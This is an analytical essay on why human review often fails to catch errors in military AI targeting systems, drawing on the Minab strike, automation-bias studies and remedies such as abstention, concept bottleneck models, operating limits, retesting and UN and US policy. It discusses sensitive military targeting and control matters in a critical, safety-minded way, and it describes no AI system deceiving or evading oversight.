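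The wording of the output also matters. Some identification aids for soldiers work like the aircraft's IFF in the Tornado case of 2003 and report "unknown" when they get no reply, even if the soldier is a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use such an aid in a simulated fight. Those who learned how reliable its feedback was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to guess.

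Some experiments find no extra deference to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch studies, one of them with civil servants, in which people didn't follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Apparent automation bias may therefore be partly ordinary deference to a source that seems authoritative. This explanation fits Minab rather well, since the classification that everyone deferred to had come from people.

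None of these experiments tested intelligence staff on real targets. Such staff have training that students lack, and they know that a mistake can kill. But they also work long hours under orders, with commanders waiting. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise reduces the effect without removing it.

### Correct alerts that people ignore

People can also trust a machine too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) gave students a computer aid to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was hidden in pictures of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, but it also raised trust in unreliable aids.

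Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. Experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s found that most people respond to alarms at about the rate that the alarms are true. On the drone's quiet road, where 16 percent of alerts were correct, an officer who behaved this way would check about one alert in six. If the officer chose alerts at random, they would find only about 15 of the 95 trucks that the detector had correctly marked, far fewer than its 95 percent detection rate suggests.

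This may have happened in the Minab case. CNN reported in July that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the database, according to Σγούρδου (2026) in the Greek edition of HuffPost. That would be a different failure from the one with the analyst's 2019 remark, which commanders never received because it was stuck in an unconnected system. A better connection wouldn't have helped with warnings that people had already decided not to act on.

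Experts can undervalue a machine's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. As a result, AI assistance didn't reliably improve their diagnoses.

### Whether a person in the loop closes the gap

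Many governments and companies respond to worries about military AI by promising that a person will approve every strike. After Minab, more than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. If "verified" means that a person reviewed it, the answer may well be yes. Intelligence staff reviewed the building repeatedly in the years before the war, and the target then went through a process that, by US doctrine, involves imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to the New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military remained high throughout.

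The value of such reviews depends on what the reviewers look at. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a person who studies current images notices 80 percent of such errors. If three people each study the images independently, an expected 0.08 errors remain (10 × 0.2³). If only the first person studies them and the others accept the verdict, two errors are expected to remain. If all three only check that the target matches its entry in the database, all ten errors remain, even though each target has three approvals. Reviewers who rely on the same data as the machine have the same problem as the two early-warning systems that share a sensor.

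Real reviewers wouldn't be fully independent even if they had the images, because a change that one person finds hard to see is probably hard for the others too. But the 2019 remark shows that examining the images can still help, since an analyst who looked at pictures of the site recognised that it had changed. The people who later approved the strike had a classification, and Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information and no older pictures to compare had little reason to doubt it. He writes that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, so this stronger check was available only to someone who was already suspicious.

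A reviewer who sees the evidence also needs time to use it. Giving each of 1,000 targets one hour of independent attention would take 25 people four ten-hour days, and would take Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm specialist 100 such days. An officer who described Lavender said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first leader, told Bloomberg that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

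There are still good reasons to keep people in the process. A person can hold back when something seems odd, as Petrov did in 1983, and a commander who must approve a strike can answer for it afterwards. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, told a panel that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately be responsible. But being responsible doesn't give the commander the missing information. People can also correct some of the detectors' errors. In Pentagon data, human analysts were much better than Maven at identifying objects, though at Barisha the software noticed something that people had overlooked. People and software can catch each other's errors only if they examine the evidence separately.

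At Minab, a human reviewer and a program reading the same entry would have made the same mistake. The officer watching the road on the drone's video can compare the label "military truck" with the picture it came from while the video is still running. If the system sends only a line of text to headquarters, the person who approves the strike has nothing to compare it with.

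## Ways to narrow the gap and what each leaves open

Human review corrects some wrong labels, but only when the reviewer has separate evidence and time to study it. Other remedies change how the system assigns labels, where people use it, or what the law allows, but most address only part of the interpretation gap. For example, training a system to recognize trucks better doesn't improve its estimate of how much a truck matters. Clear orders also don't prevent a detector from mistaking a grocer's truck for an army truck.

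| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Must users know what the system will treat as a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when unsure | Category, where the system is in doubt | No |
| Models built on named concepts | Category | No, but they can see the grounds for each label |
| Training on human judgements | Category | No |
| Repairing misunderstandings in conversation | Category, value and instruction | Partly, because the system shows its interpretation |
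| Limits on area, time and target type | Category, and part of the instruction | Yes, or they can't choose the limits |
| Testing and retesting | Category | No, unless the results reach them |
| Machine-readable intent | Value and instruction | No |
| US rules on autonomous weapons | All three, indirectly | In general terms |
| A future UN instrument | Undecided | Undecided |

### Letting the system abstain

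A system can withhold its label when its confidence is low and leave the vehicle to a person. *Coverage* is the share of vehicles it still labels. Suppose the detector has to call each of 1,000 vehicles military or civilian, so that its confidence in its choice is never below 0.5, and suppose it is calibrated:

| Confidence | Vehicles | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 500 | 5 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 25 |
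| 0.60 to 0.80 | 150 | 45 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 100 | 45 |

If the detector labels all 1,000 vehicles, 12 percent of its labels are wrong. With a confidence cutoff of 0.6, it labels 90 percent of the vehicles, and 8.3 percent of those labels are wrong. A cutoff of 0.8 gives 75 percent coverage and 4 percent errors, and a cutoff of 0.95 gives 50 percent and 1 percent. Each higher cutoff passes more vehicles to a person for every error it avoids. Moving from no cutoff to 0.6 avoids 45 errors and passes on 100 vehicles, while moving from 0.8 to 0.95 avoids 25 errors and passes on another 250. At a minute per vehicle, a person needs more than eight hours to review the 500 below the highest cutoff.

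Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). On ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9 percent probability that the error rate was at most 2 percent when the network answered for almost 60 percent of the images. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as those used to choose the cutoff for answering.

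Abstention works only if the system's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the army sells 20 of its old trucks to farmers, and the detector still labels them military with a confidence of 0.97. The errors among the top 500 vehicles would rise from 5 to about 25, and a confidence cutoff of 0.95 would catch none of the new errors. Unfamiliar objects can also get high confidence scores. People and networks are often unsure about different pictures, so the officer may be confident about a picture where the detector's confidence is low.

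A system that abstains also needs a safe default action. A weapon can hold its fire, but a car travelling at 45 mph has no neutral action. The Uber software in Tempe in effect abstained when it labelled the woman "other", and it then treated her as stationary.

### Models built on concepts that people can name

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts features that people have named, such as "canvas cover" or "army markings", and computes the label from those features alone. If the officer sees that the detector has mistaken a bakery's logo for army markings, they can switch that feature off and the label will change. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the design on X-ray grading and bird identification. The design was about as accurate as ordinary networks, and correcting wrong concepts during use improved its accuracy significantly.

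A network may not respond to what a concept's name describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) examined which parts of an image drove the predicted concepts and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A network could therefore predict "army markings" from mud or the shape of the cab.

Annotators also have to mark every concept in the training images, which is slow. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, let the network find its own concepts, which people then name by looking at the pictures that trigger them. Each concept *j* is either present (*c*ⱼ = 1) or absent (*c*ⱼ = 0), and the score for category *i* is

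Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *c*ⱼ, summed over all concepts *j*,

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the concept for that category. In one example, the model recognised a small bird, the dark-eyed junco, from concepts that seem to cover its eyes, beak and wings. It also detected a tree trunk, which counted for less.

With only 30 concepts for an image collection of 200 categories, the model was still up to 17 percent more accurate than the next best method of its kind. Across seven collections, it nearly matched ordinary networks. The team had 72 people answer 18 questions each, such as which picture in a set didn't belong, and reports that participants found the model's concepts easier to interpret. Naming concepts by machine worked less well. CLIP, a popular network that matches images with text, was often wrong about which concepts a picture contained, even for pictures similar to its training data.

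The model computes new weights for every picture, so "canvas cover" can count towards "military" in one image and hardly matter in the next. The officer can read why this truck got its label, but that explanation doesn't provide a rule for which trucks will get it tomorrow. Visual concepts also leave out facts that a picture doesn't show, such as who requisitioned the van.

### Training on human judgements

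Developers can also train a network to group things as people do, rather than adding named concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained a teacher network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, then trained other networks to copy the structure of its representations. The retrained networks agreed more closely with people and did better on a range of ordinary tasks, including some with unfamiliar data.

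An officer may still group vehicles differently from the people in that study. Collecting the officer's own judgements would be quick for a short list: thirty types of vehicle form 4,060 possible triplets, which would take under six hours to judge at five seconds each. It is unclear whether so few answers would be enough to reshape a large network.

Similarity also doesn't determine an object's category or value. A network could learn to judge an army truck similar to a civilian lorry of the same make, as an officer would, and still have to decide which one it is looking at. The officer might want to stop a fuel truck and ignore the empty lorry beside it, although the two look nearly alike. Asking people "which of these three would you treat differently?" might capture some of this difference, but their answers would depend on the mission, so the network would need new answers for each one.

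### Repairing a misunderstanding as it happens

People who mean different things by the same words usually find out by talking. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way for a person and an AI system to do the same. In its example, someone asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the person replies "make it less childish", the system may change the wrong thing, because the reply doesn't show which part of the interpretation was wrong.

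One approach is to describe each side's interpretation as a *frame*, a list of the attributes that matter, their preferred values, the relations and constraints between them, and their priorities. Two frames can differ in any of these. For the request "vehicles the army is using", a system's frame might contain colour, markings and position in a convoy, while the officer's also contains who is driving, so the system's frame is missing an attribute. If both frames include the cargo but only the officer's puts fuel first, they differ in priority.

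An *alignment move* directly changes one part of the interpretation. The officer could add the driver to the list, move fuel to the top, or correct the broader framing by explaining that the aim is to find a depot. Unlike most other methods, an alignment move can address all three kinds of gap.

The researchers developed the framework from earlier literature and existing interfaces, in more than 200 hours of discussion. Their examples from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing show how a repair could go but not how often it would succeed. They also state that the frame on the screen may not accurately show the model's internal state. After the officer adds "who is driving", a system might list it but keep sorting vehicles by colour, so the officer still has to check its later labels. The exchange also takes time, so it suits planning better than a minute-long decision like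 the Patriot crew's.

### Limits on area, time and target type

Commanders can also leave the system as it is and restrict where and when it operates. In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as an artillery shell aimed at a place, from those that apply force to a "what", such as a mine or a heat-seeking munition. Someone who uses the second kind doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike. But if the area and time are small enough, the commander may know what will be in the area during that time.

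Let *r* be the number of objects per square kilometre per hour that fit the target profile but aren't intended targets, *A* the area and *T* the time. The expected number of wrong matches is *rAT*, and if they turn up independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−*rAT*).

With *r* = 0.02, a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for a day will meet 4.8 such objects on average, and the chance of meeting at least one is above 99 percent. If the same weapon, with the same crude categories, searches one square kilometre for half an hour, the chance is 1 percent.

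*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR report (Puscas, 2022), describes three forms of control that diplomats widely accept as practical limits. These are control over the weapon's parameters (including its target types), over the environment, and over the interaction between people and the weapon during use. The chair of the UN expert group proposed similar wording, under which people would constrain a weapon's tasks, target profiles, time frame and scope of movement in each attack.

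Limits of this kind move the decision earlier. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls this *prior control*, as opposed to *real-time control*. Prior control gives people more time to think, but their information is older when the weapon acts. In the paper's naval examples, a guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. A mine that explodes at a certain acoustic signature is harder to classify, as is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat. A looser description of the target leaves more for the machine to interpret.

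This remedy depends on the commander knowing the target profile and the traffic, and it is easiest to apply where few civilians go. On the officer's road, a family could drive into the area a minute after the commander last checked. Limits also don't help anyone judge whether a target is worth attacking. They would not have helped in Minab, because the missiles struck a building at a known location that people had listed wrongly.

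### Testing before use and after a change

As with Moyes's heat-seeking weapon, trials have to include things that the system should leave alone. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon attacks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles and no attacks. The result holds only for a similar mix of vehicles in similar conditions.

Changes to the system make some of that evidence out of date. Suppose an update raises a detector's accuracy from 95 to 96 percent. The new version could correct the old one's errors on 4 percent of vehicles but mislabel 3 percent that the old one got right. An officer who had learned which lorries confused the old version would then be watching for the wrong ones.

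The need for speed is putting pressure on US retesting policy. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, which bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When one part of the military has cleared a system, others that face the same threat must use its paperwork to speed up their own approvals.

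Much of this is sensible, since repeating an identical test teaches little. But two bases can face the same drones against different backgrounds. A detector tested at a desert base may produce different false alarms at a port with flocks of gulls, even though the device and the threat are unchanged. Whether it is tested again would depend on whether the move counts as a new use or a material change. The memo also says that delivering a system is not a success until operators have the training to use it lawfully and safely.

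### Passing on the commander's intent

Armies have long had to give orders to people who will face situations their commanders didn't foresee. One answer is *mission command*, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace to the Prussian army in *Meaningful Human Command*. The commander explains what to achieve and how much risk to accept, and leaves the method to subordinates. The core of the order is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state.

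If a machine could use such a statement, it would narrow the instruction gap. The drone's order might have the purpose "find the depot", the task "follow military trucks" and the constraint "no strikes before the depot is located". Engineers have developed restricted languages for orders, such as the Coalition Battle Management Language, whose messages set out who should do what, where, when and why. Software can check such a message for missing parts and block a strike that breaks a constraint.

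Using the purpose to decide what to do in new situations is much harder. If the first truck turns back halfway, a corporal who knows the purpose will probably wait for the next one, while software that has only the task may follow the truck home. Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles of mission command with what machines can do and answered "Yes and No" for several, depending on context. Their proposal is based on an imagined operation, so it includes no error rates.

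A machine-readable order also leaves the category gap open. "Military truck" in the order means whatever the drone's detector labels as one, and the form doesn't show the commander what that includes. Even if the order identifies the depot exactly as the commander intended, the drone could still follow a grocer's lorry that its detector has labelled a military truck.

### The US directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and, as far as is publicly known, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The weapons must undergo realistic testing, with further tests after software changes. They must also keep to a time frame and area consistent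 with what their commanders and operators intend, or stop or ask for input.

The 2023 directive requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand the functions, capabilities and limits of a weapon's autonomy. But an operator could meet that standard by knowing that a detector is 95 percent accurate and does badly in snow, without knowing which civilian lorries the weapon would attack. The directive also doesn't ban weapons whose conditions for selecting a target nobody can state. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

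In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Gallego (2026), a US senator, had warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision could compress testing or curtail commanders' judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, holds that the definitions only need updating. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that definitions wouldn't help much and that the Pentagon should build human control into the weapons.

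*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. The revised doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

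### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a text.

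*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The states agreed to elaborate an instrument with no fixed content or legal status.

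An expert group now has two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons and recommend whether they should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners thought the process would only delay a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto.

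The agreed mandate does not require users to know what a weapon will treat as a target. The ICRC wants states to change this by prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, which its 2021 position describes as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others.

### Understanding or tested performance

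Moyes would likewise prohibit systems whose target conditions "cannot effectively be understood", along with those that could change these conditions. That would presumably exclude a detector that kept learning after it left the factory. Users of permitted systems would have a duty to understand them.

The Pentagon's current policy is to buy autonomous systems based on proven results. In an October 2026 letter about a new programme, Project Agincourt, officials Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote, "Evidence will decide outcomes". They meant evidence from competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised not to declare any system ready "on paper". The letter is about purchasing and leaves Moyes's point unanswered.

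There is a serious case for judging weapons by how they perform, even when people can't read the rules they follow. Nobody can state exactly how a sentry recognises an enemy, yet armies trust sentries after training and experience. A rule that people can read may also be a terrible one. A landmine detonates under enough pressure, whoever applies it, and the Patriot's written criteria for identifying a missile also matched a Tornado jet. A ban on systems whose rules people can't read could leave cruder weapons in use.

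A test score is an average over the vehicles in the test. Suppose a trained detector attacks one civilian vehicle in 100 in trials, and a commander uses it on a road with 300 of them, expecting three wrong attacks. Suppose also that 50 of the 300 are old army lorries that farmers now drive. The trials included no such lorries, and the detector attacks 80 percent of them, so it hits more than 40 civilian vehicles in all. If the weapon had been one that homes in on any warm engine, the commander would have known that all 300 were in danger and kept it off the road. The more accurate weapon does more harm in this example because the commander relied on its test score when deciding to use it.

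The trials should have included old army lorries, but testers can include only the kinds of vehicle they think of. If "understood" means that someone can follow the computation from image to label, Moyes's rule would ban almost every modern neural network. But his reason for the rule is less demanding, namely that a commander needs to know what else falls within the profile to judge an attack's likely effects. Trials can supply much of that knowledge if testers report the results separately for ambulances, buses, farm lorries and so on.

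On this reading, the two approaches agree about a weapon used against incoming missiles over open sea, where there are few kinds of object to test. They still differ about the road, because someone has to bear the risk from untested objects. Moyes's rule bars the weapon there until its users know what it will attack. A policy that counts combat performance as evidence lets users learn some of this in combat, so it relies on an honest count of wrong strikes. Such a count can't be taken for granted, since the US military never released the results of its second review of the Barisha strike.
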